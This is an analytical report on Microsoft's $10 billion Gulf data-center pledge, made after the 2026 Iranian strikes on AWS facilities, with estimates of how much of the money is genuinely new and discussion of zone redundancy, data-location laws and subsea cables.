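In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, and were possibly the first on data centers in wartime, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

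A second Amazon availability zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. By the end of that month, Amazon was warning that repairs would take several months and had stopped billing customers in both regions. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have confirmed the strike.

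In two updates on 15 September, Amazon said that Iranian strikes on its facilities had left some customer data permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In Bahrain, Amazon cannot recover anything that customers had stored only in that region. In the UAE, the permanent loss affects one of three zones, and Amazon is still working on the other two. Amazon said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised only another update in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, but Amazon has not said how many lost data.

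### Microsoft's own facilities

The Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have targeted a Microsoft data center in the region. Microsoft said it had no evidence of an attack and that its regional data centers were operating normally, PYMNTS reported.

Microsoft's denial is credible. Thousands of customers would have noticed the loss of an Azure zone within minutes, as they did with Amazon's, and there appears to be no public report of such a loss. Damage to an unfinished building would be easier to hide. The denial also covers only the period before Microsoft made it, and the danger continued. Attackers had largely spared the UAE since May, but several other Gulf countries still faced threats in September, according to the Reuters story in Geo News.

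Microsoft does not appear to have announced a pause in any project in the four states. It did not postpone the public opening date for its Saudi region in the first six months of the war. An unannounced delay is possible, particularly in Kuwait, where Microsoft had published no timetable.

There is slightly more evidence of redesign. ServerNews noted that Microsoft had said it was developing a new approach to the physical security of data centers, but gave no details for the Gulf. The UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Such protection could add a lot to Microsoft's investment in the region without adding any computing capacity. If stronger structures raised building costs by 10 percent, from an assumed $11 million per megawatt, a 200-megawatt project would cost $220 million more.

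ServerNews has also reported that the war worsened shortages of building materials and data center components, so some of the added money may simply pay for prewar projects that now cost more.

### How several zones can fail together

Suppose a bank runs its payment system in all three zones of a region. A load balancer, software that distributes incoming work, sends each payment to a working zone. The database there copies the payment to at least one other zone before confirming it to the customer. If a fire stops one zone, the load balancer sends new payments to the other two, which together hold every confirmed payment.

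The bank must pay for spare capacity to make this work. If it needs 90 servers at busy times, 30 in each of the three zones are enough until one zone fails. The remaining two then need 45 each, so the bank has to rent 135 servers instead of 90. If two zones fail, the last one has only half the servers the bank needs. Many databases would then stop accepting payments, because they require two of the three copies to agree before they record anything.

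This design depends on zones failing independently. If each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of service on a given day, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more of three zones are out on the same day is about 3 in a million. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker targets several zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the March strikes took out two of Amazon's three UAE zones at once. Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

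Putting the zones much farther apart would slow the copying of data between them. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so copying a payment to a zone 50 kilometers away and waiting for the reply takes at least half a millisecond. At 1,000 kilometers, it takes at least ten. A large system makes thousands of these copies every second, so providers keep zones fairly close together, where one drone campaign can reach them all. The zones may also depend on the same power grid, fuel deliveries, water supply and fiber routes, which BCG's *Reframing Resilience* lists as common to every type of data center.

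Microsoft's zones work on the same principle as Amazon's, and there is no public evidence that they would survive a similar attack better. Microsoft's second UAE region adds only limited protection, since Iran could reach both Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

If a cable is cut, all three zones may keep running while customers abroad cannot reach them and copies of data cannot leave the country. Local users may also lose service if an application depends on a sign-in system or database elsewhere.

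### Keeping a copy abroad

A copy in another country protects against the loss of a whole region. Because of the distance, the bank would normally confirm a payment before sending the copy. If it sends copies every five minutes, the bank could lose up to five minutes of payment records in an attack. Storing the copies is fairly cheap, but the bank would still need hours or days to rent servers and restart its systems. Keeping servers ready abroad shortens the interruption but costs much more. Cloud customers generally have to arrange this protection themselves. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concluded that only copies or systems outside the region protect against several zones failing at once.

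Data-location laws restrict this option to different degrees in the four states. These were the main rules before the war:

- The UAE's 2019 law on health data bars hospitals from storing or sending patient records abroad, apart from exceptions that the health ministry allows. The central bank requires banks to keep their main customer records in the country.
- Saudi Arabia's personal data law permits transfers abroad under certain conditions, but other rules generally keep the most sensitive government data in the kingdom.
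- Kuwait's communications regulator ranks data by sensitivity and restricts foreign hosting of the higher levels.
- Qatar's 2016 privacy law is more permissive about transfers, though individual regulators can impose their own limits.

Regulators may have granted exceptions since the attacks. Ukraine's parliament did something similar days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when it changed the law to let the government move data to the cloud. Microsoft then helped move much of that data out of the country. A state could also use a "data embassy", a data center abroad where its own law still applies to its data. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments set these up in the kingdom.

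The location of customers' backups affects how much of Microsoft's spending could count toward its $10 billion pledge. If a Kuwaiti ministry kept its second copy in Dubai or Dammam, the spending on servers could count, but if the copy went to Ireland, Microsoft would earn the revenue and spend the money outside the Gulf. In *Why infrastructure resilience is becoming a strategic advantage*, Hazem Nabih, Microsoft's regional technology officer, argued for combining sovereignty "anchored in law" with "thoughtful distribution", which leaves open how far from home the data may go.

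### The digital resilience programme

Smith told Reuters that Microsoft had supported local partners with digital resilience assessments even in the first week of the war. Such an assessment usually identifies an organization's essential systems, locates their data, and estimates how long recovery would take. By September, Microsoft was helping Gulf countries with readiness and critical data protection as part of a wider initiative.

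ServerNews reported that Microsoft also said it would extend its promises to governments on data sovereignty and continuity of service, and that it backed an expansion of cyber defense work in the Gulf. Cyber defense matters even when no drone gets through, because an attacker who deletes a ministry's records and backups over the internet does much the same damage as a missile.

Most of this is work by specialists, so it probably costs little next to data centers. If Microsoft employed 200 people on it (a guess) at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, it would spend $60 million a year and about $260 million by the end of 2030, or 2.6 percent of the pledge. Warner wrote that the whole $10 billion was meant to shore up the region's digital resilience, which is accurate only if ordinary data center construction counts as resilience.

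### The $400 million for cables

Microsoft's plan to spend more than $400 million on subsea and overland connections addresses a vulnerability to cable damage that predates the war. Cable damage in the Red Sea in February 2024 affected a quarter of the data traffic between Asia and Europe, according to Steptoe's *Iran War Threatens Strait of Hormuz Subsea Internet Cables*. Dawn's *Microsoft cloud platform hit by cable cuts in Red Sea* reported that further cuts in September 2025 slowed Azure traffic in parts of the Middle East.

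Qatar and Kuwait are more exposed to cable disruption in the Gulf than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that Qatar and Kuwait have few alternatives to cables through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE also has cables along the Gulf of Oman and land links through its neighbors, and Saudi Arabia has a Red Sea coast. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran Targeted Submarine Internet Cables in the Arabian Gulf* (2026) warned that the cables in the Gulf lie so close together that a single dragged anchor could disrupt several.

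Microsoft does not appear to have named any route, cable system or partner. A land route from Kuwait or Qatar across Saudi Arabia would avoid Hormuz, but traffic for Europe might then be affected by the problems in the Red Sea. A route north through Iraq and Turkey would avoid both.

Subsea cable plausibly costs $40,000 per kilometer, so $400 million would pay for about 10,000 kilometers, enough for one new sea route from the Gulf to southern Europe. Cloud companies often buy a share of a cable instead, or the long-term use of a few fibers in an existing one. This would give Microsoft more capacity, but if the cable followed the usual path, one anchor could still cut it along with the other cables there.

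The $400 million for cables is probably separate from the $10 billion pledged for the four countries. ServerNews called it additional, Reuters wrote that Microsoft "also plans" to invest it, and the Chinese report carried by Sina lists it as a second plan. Warner mentioned the data centers and cables together as one move but didn't add up the sums. The cable money is for the Middle East as a whole, so some of it could pay for work in Oman, Iraq or Jordan, which the $10 billion doesn't cover. Microsoft could still have counted some of the cable work inside the four countries in both figures.

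### What has no trace before the war

The table compares the main parts of the September announcement with what was public before 28 February 2026.

| Part of the announcement | Public before the war | Apparently added since |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Regions running in the UAE and Qatar, built in Saudi Arabia and planned in Kuwait; 200 megawatts from Khazna | No named site or stated capacity |
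| Sovereign cloud | Already on offer, including versions that work without an internet connection | Wider promises to governments |
| Cybersecurity | Already part of Microsoft's work in the region | Larger Gulf operations, with no published size |
| Resilience assessments | No regional programme found | Begun in the first week of the war |
| Subsea and overland connections | No regional budget found | More than $400 million |

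Microsoft was already talking about resilience before the war began. On 25 February, three days before the first strike, TechAfrica News (2026) carried its announcement of new sovereign cloud features for the Middle East. Naim Yazbeck, Microsoft's president for the Middle East and Africa, said they would help the region build "resilient, future-ready digital ecosystems". Amr Kamel, the company's UAE general manager, also said the 200-megawatt expansion would improve security and resilience, according to Nukta. The expansion was already part of the UAE programme, so its cost is not a wartime addition.

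The promises to governments resemble the assurances about continuity of service that Microsoft gave European governments in April 2025, when they were worried about political pressure from Washington. The September announcement also included environmental aims, such as cooling systems that consume no water where possible. ServerNews reported that these aims follow from the company's existing global goals.

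The assessments and the cable budget are the most likely to be real additions. For the cables, though, the evidence shows only that Microsoft hadn't announced the sum before. It had good reason to plan new routes after the cable cuts of 2024 and 2025, and may have approved the money before the war without publishing it. If the cable budget is separate from the $10 billion, it also can't explain any increase within that total.

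Smith's claim that Microsoft added to its plans is still plausible, because the company could have ordered more servers without naming a site. But if TMTPost and Bloomberg are right about the overlap with the UAE programme, only about $2.1 billion would be left to cover both Microsoft's prewar plans in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait and any wartime additions in all four states.

### Reassurance or expansion

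The timing suggests that the pledge was meant as reassurance. Microsoft made it eight days after Amazon admitted that customers' data was permanently lost. On the day of that admission, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, described the outages as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. A bank that moves its systems to Azure commits itself for years and wants to know that Microsoft will stay. Governments that had staked their economic plans on AI needed the same assurance. A large total naming four countries provides it without committing Microsoft to any particular building. Combs reported that Smith also encouraged governments by speaking of the Middle East's "opportunity to lead", without specifying amounts.

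Demand is the first reason to expand. Microsoft said in its November 2025 post that its infrastructure challenge in the UAE was keeping pace with demand, and the war then removed much of Amazon's capacity. Organizations that must keep data in the UAE could not follow Amazon's other customers abroad, so some of them probably turned to Microsoft. Protecting systems against outages also takes more equipment. The bank that rents 135 servers to survive the loss of one zone would need another 90 or so to run its full system from a second Gulf country. IDC found in July that the region was "doubling down" on cloud and AI despite the attacks.

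But some of that demand may have left the Gulf permanently. Most of Amazon's affected customers had re-established their operations in other regions by September, and those free to stay abroad have little reason to return while the threat lasts. Other companies may respond to Amazon's losses by putting their backups, or even their main systems, outside the Gulf.

The announcement's date and vagueness fit an effort to reassure better than they fit an expansion, since a company with large new projects would normally name at least one. Smith cited security as the reason for the lack of detail, but Microsoft had publicized the location and November opening of its Saudi region only three weeks earlier, during the war. Some expansion probably occurred, because demand and the easing of US chip rules in July both favored it. The cable plan is the only apparent wartime addition for which Microsoft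 has published a figure.

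## Estimating how much of the $10 billion is new

A first estimate of how much of the September pledge is newly announced is the $10 billion minus the UAE spending that Microsoft had already announced for the same years. The remainder has to cover all the pledged spending in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, and any increase in the UAE.

This estimate subtracts nothing for the other three states because Microsoft never published a cost for its work there. In 2023, a Saudi minister gave a figure of $2.1 billion for the Saudi region. If a third of that was still unspent in September 2026, the newly announced part would be $700 million smaller than the figures below. The figures below are all estimates based on published totals, and Microsoft has not confirmed any of them.

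### The main case

The main case assumes that the pledge is exactly $10 billion and includes all of Microsoft's UAE spending from 23 September 2026 to the end of 2029. It also assumes that Microsoft spends the $7.9 billion left in the UAE programme evenly over 2026 to 2029.

Spread evenly, $7.9 billion comes to $1.975 billion a year. About 73 percent of 2026 had passed by 23 September, so Microsoft would have spent about $1.44 billion by then, leaving $6.46 billion. Subtracting that from the $10 billion pledge leaves about $3.5 billion that is newly announced. The remaining 65 percent of the pledge would be UAE money that Microsoft had already announced in November 2025.

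Bloomberg and TMTPost both count the whole $7.9 billion as part of the pledge, which leaves only about $2.1 billion that is new. TMTPost probably worked from the company's text or a news agency's summary of it, because it mentions the overlap in its sentence on what Microsoft announced and lists the four states in the same order as the outlets that seem to have followed that text. The two reports may not be independent, though, since TMTPost's Chinese newsflash could easily have drawn on Bloomberg.

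Even so, they are better evidence about the starting date than the phrase "between now and 2030" in the Reuters story in Geo News, which a reporter could have written without asking when Microsoft's count begins. The remainder is therefore more likely to be $2.1 billion than $3.5 billion.

If the count begins in January, Microsoft had already spent part of the $10 billion when it announced the pledge. If spending is even, that part would be $1.44 billion in the UAE, plus whatever the company had spent in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait since January. No more than about $8.6 billion would be future spending.

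### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the table changes the main case in the way described and keeps its other assumptions.

| Change to the main case | UAE money inside the $10 billion | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Counting starts on 1 July 2026 | $6.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Counting starts in January 2026 | $7.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Half of the UAE's planned capital expenditure fell before the announcement | $4.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
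| Only a tenth of it did | $6.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| The pledge leaves out half of the UAE's running costs | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| The pledge includes 2030, and UAE spending continues at the same rate | $8.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Counting starts in January 2026 and includes 2030 | $9.9 billion | $0.1 billion |

The highest remainder, $5.3 billion, assumes that Microsoft spent half of its planned UAE capital expenditure for 2026 to 2029 in less than nine months. Half of the planned $5.5 billion would be $2.75 billion, a pace of about $3.8 billion a year, or two and a half times the average for 2023 to 2025.

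Microsoft had reasons to spend early. It had held new chip licenses since September 2025, and its UAE general manager, Amr Kamel, spoke of adding 200 megawatts "by 2026", according to Nukta. But the chips under those licenses probably cost no more than about $420 million. The buildings would add $2.2 billion at an assumed $11 million per megawatt. On a finance lease, however, Microsoft would not record that cost until the space was ready, and none of the space appears to have been running by early December. Much of the spending on this project therefore probably fell after the announcement, so the row with a tenth is more realistic than the row with half.

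The row that leaves out running costs applies if the "operating expenditure" TradeArabia reported excludes the cost of goods sold, which is included in the UAE figures. TMTPost's account contradicts this case, because the $7.9 billion it places inside the pledge includes the cost of goods sold. Microsoft did not publish how its running costs divide between operating expenditure and the cost of goods sold, so the half used in the table is a guess.

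In the two rows that include 2030, the subtraction removes almost $2 billion that Microsoft had never announced, because the UAE programme stops at the end of 2029. Strictly speaking, that money is newly announced, but it would only continue UAE spending at the old pace for another year, which few readers would call a new investment. With it removed, $1.6 billion remains for the other three countries and any UAE increase.

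The last row is close to impossible. It leaves about $125 million for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait together over five years, when filling a modest 30-megawatt Saudi region with ordinary servers could cost $360 million. At least one of the row's assumptions must be wrong. If Bloomberg and TMTPost are right about the $7.9 billion, the most likely error is the end date, and the pledge would end with 2029, as the UAE programme does. Microsoft could also be planning to spend less in the UAE in 2030 than the row assumes, or well over $10 billion in total.

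### How much "more than" can hide

Microsoft put "more than" before both the $10 billion and the $7.9 billion. The two phrases don't blur the result equally.

The UAE figure is fairly precise. Microsoft put the whole programme at $15.2 billion and the first period at just over $7.3 billion. If it rounded the total to the nearest $100 million, the programme is at most $15.25 billion and the second period can't be much above $7.95 billion, so the uncertainty is about $50 million.

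The pledge has no such ceiling. A company that expected to spend $11 billion would usually, though not always, say so, which suggests a total between $10 billion and $11 billion. On that assumption, the remainder is between $2.1 billion and $3.1 billion if the count starts in January, and between $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion in the main case.

A small percentage error in the total produces a much larger percentage error in the estimate of what is new. If Microsoft actually plans $10.5 billion, the total is 5 percent above the headline figure, but the newly announced part grows from $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion, or by almost a quarter.

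Bloomberg's statement that about $2 billion was new could narrow this range if the figure came from Microsoft, because the company's internal total would then have to be close to $10 billion. But a reporter may have just subtracted $7.9 billion from $10 billion, in which case the figure adds no new information.

### What the remainder would have to buy

Another check on the $2.1 billion is whether it could pay for the work Microsoft envisions outside the UAE. Microsoft has not published the size or cost of that work, so the following calculation is only rough.

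Suppose that Microsoft builds a 30-megawatt region in Kuwait. At $11 million per megawatt for the buildings and $12 million per megawatt for ordinary servers, it would cost $690 million. Filling an equally large Saudi region with servers would cost $360 million, and replacing 15 megawatts of aging servers in Doha another $180 million. Running costs are harder to guess, but Microsoft planned about $600 million a year for them in the UAE. If the other three states together need half as much, their running costs would total $1.2 billion over four years.

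The total is about $2.4 billion, slightly more than the $2.1 billion available from January 2026. The two figures are compatible because the inputs are rough. Microsoft could easily spend less than $2.1 billion if it builds more slowly in Kuwait or if it had already bought many of the Saudi servers in 2025.

But this leaves almost nothing for an increase in UAE spending, and it assumes ordinary cloud regions. Filling the Kuwaiti region with AI chips would raise the cost of its servers from $360 million to about $860 million and bring the total to $2.9 billion. So if only $2.1 billion is new, Microsoft is probably not planning large AI data centers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait before 2030. It could put a few racks of AI chips in each country and serve heavier workloads from the UAE, where it no longer needs an export license for each shipment.

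The main case's $3.5 billion would cover a similar list from September 2026, with about nine months less of running costs, and leave more than $1 billion for additional chips in the UAE or for sturdier buildings. Brad Smith said Microsoft was adding to its prewar plans. The $3.5 billion fits that remark somewhat better than the smaller remainder does, but this is weak evidence because he gave no amount.

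### If the $10 billion came on top of the UAE programme

On its own, Hale's headline, which refers to "new multi-billion dollar sums", could reasonably be read to mean that the whole $10 billion was additional. Microsoft would then be planning to spend about $16.5 billion in the four states after 23 September 2026, made up of the $10 billion and the $6.46 billion left in the UAE programme. Counting both from January, the total would be $17.9 billion.

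Smith's phrase "adding to" fits the reading that the $10 billion excludes the UAE build-out Microsoft had already made public, and Microsoft could afford the larger total. His phrase "ongoing build-out" fits that reading poorly, because the UAE build-out was the largest Microsoft had made public in the region. Without it, "ongoing" would have to refer mainly to Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft finished the buildings in 2024, and to Qatar, where it has announced no expansion.

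Microsoft's November 2025 post also suggests that the $10 billion may not all be new. In that post, the company combined money already spent, projects under way and steps not yet announced into one figure, $15.2 billion. It used the word "additional" when describing an increase, such as the equivalent of 60,400 "additional" A100 chips. The reports that seem to follow its September text give a total for four countries and don't call it additional.

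The strongest objection to the rival reading is commercial. If Microsoft intended to spend $16.5 billion or more, it had every reason to publish that figure, rather than $10 billion, to worried governments and customers. Bloomberg and TMTPost also report the overlap, so that reading is very unlikely.

A partial overlap is harder to exclude. Microsoft might, for example, have counted all of its UAE capital expenditure in the $10 billion but only some of its running costs there, as in the $4.5 billion case above. Or it might have raised its UAE budget since November 2025, perhaps after the July export rule, and included both the old budget and the increase. The $2.1 billion remainder would then still be correct, but it would include the UAE increase, leaving less for the other three states.

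### Why newly announced money may be old

The newly decided part of the pledge is smaller than the remainder because Microsoft had already planned work in the other three states without publishing the cost.

Saudi Arabia is the clearest case. Microsoft gave customers an opening date for its cloud region there before the war, and a company that does so has normally budgeted for the servers and, at least roughly, for the staff and electricity the region needs in its first years. All this spending falls in the remainder and counts as new only because Microsoft had never announced a figure for it.

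The same is true of Qatar, where Microsoft already runs a region. Kuwait is less clear, because Microsoft had announced only an intention there.

Suppose that before the war, Microsoft had internally planned to spend $1.5 billion in the three states over the period of the pledge. If the remainder is $2.1 billion, $600 million is newly decided, or 6 percent of the $10 billion. If the remainder is $3.5 billion, $2 billion is newly decided. If the prewar plans were for $2 billion instead, the newly decided amount would fall to $100 million or $1.5 billion, respectively.

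The $1.5 billion figure is invented, and no public information supports a better estimate, but the rough costs above suggest that it isn't unreasonably high. Saudi servers, replacements in Doha and four years of running costs come to about $1.7 billion, without any construction in Kuwait. If the remainder is $2.1 billion, most of the newly announced money would therefore continue existing operations or equip a finished region.

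### Spending per year

Finally, "new" can mean spending above the earlier yearly rate. If the pledge starts on 23 September 2026, $10 billion averages about $2.3 billion a year through the end of 2030, or $3.1 billion a year through the end of 2029. Microsoft spent about $1.93 billion a year in the UAE from 2023 to 2025, excluding its stake in G42.

The pledge covers four countries but the earlier rate covers only one, so the 21 to 58 percent increase between them isn't a reliable measure of new spending. The earlier rate leaves out what Microsoft was spending during those years on construction in Saudi Arabia and on running its cloud region in Qatar.

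The Saudi minister's figure allows a rough correction. If Microsoft spent the $2.1 billion evenly between the region's announcement in February 2023 and its planned opening in November 2026, it spent $560 million a year. Adding that to the UAE figure gives about $2.5 billion a year for the two countries. The table shows how much of the $10 billion exceeds each earlier rate. A negative figure means Microsoft would be spending more slowly than before.

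| Period of the pledge | Above the earlier UAE rate | Above the earlier UAE and Saudi rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to end of 2029 | $2.3 billion | About zero |
| January 2026 to end of 2030 | $0.3 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 23 September 2026 to end of 2029 | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 23 September 2026 to end of 2030 | $1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The right-hand column compares more similar things, but it depends on a number that Microsoft never confirmed. If the company spent only half of the $2.1 billion by November 2026, the Saudi rate was $280 million a year, and each figure in that column rises by between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion. Including spending in Qatar, which the column omits, would lower the figures.

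Bloomberg's and TMTPost's accounts best support a period from January 2026 to the end of 2029, over which the pledge averages $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly the combined UAE and Saudi rate. Microsoft may therefore have pledged to spend about as much per year in the Gulf as before, while shifting from Saudi construction to servers and work in Kuwait. Spending could still rise during the period, which would fit Warner's description of "accelerating investment."

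### The Gulf's share of Microsoft's spending

Microsoft reported $37.5 billion of capital expenditure worldwide, including finance leases, for the last three months of 2025. At that pace, it would spend as much as the whole Gulf pledge in about 25 days, and as much as the newly announced part ($2.1 billion to $3.5 billion) in five to nine days.

This comparison overstates the pledge's share of Microsoft's worldwide spending, because the $10 billion includes running costs and the worldwide figure doesn't. Capital expenditure makes up about 70 percent of the UAE plan for 2026 to 2029. If the same proportion holds for the pledge, about $7 billion of it is capital expenditure, or between $1.6 billion and $2.1 billion a year from September 2026. That is 1.1 to 1.4 percent of the roughly $150 billion a year that Microsoft was spending worldwide at the end of 2025. The share is smaller if worldwide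 spending has risen since then.

The Gulf's share of Microsoft's capital expenditure used to be larger. Microsoft's worldwide capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025 was about $235 billion. The UAE's $4.6 billion was about 2 percent of that, before counting anything in Saudi Arabia or Qatar. If worldwide spending continued at its late-2025 pace, a 2 percent share for the four states would be $3 billion a year, or nearly $10 billion by the end of 2029, excluding running costs. The pledge falls well short of this unless all of it is additional to the UAE programme, which is unlikely.

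The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because the UAE figure may leave out finance leases. If it does, the UAE's earlier share was higher than 2 percent, and the decline is steeper. Much of the worldwide increase went into very large AI data centers in the United States, and spending in a region can grow steadily while its share of the total shrinks. The falling share therefore doesn't mean that Microsoft has lost interest in the Gulf.

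Still, the comparison makes it more plausible that most of the pledge continues earlier plans. Microsoft's quarterly capital expenditure grew almost fivefold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from $7.8 billion to $37.5 billion. If the company had wanted to expand in the Gulf at close to that pace, the new money alone would have far exceeded $2 billion or $3 billion.
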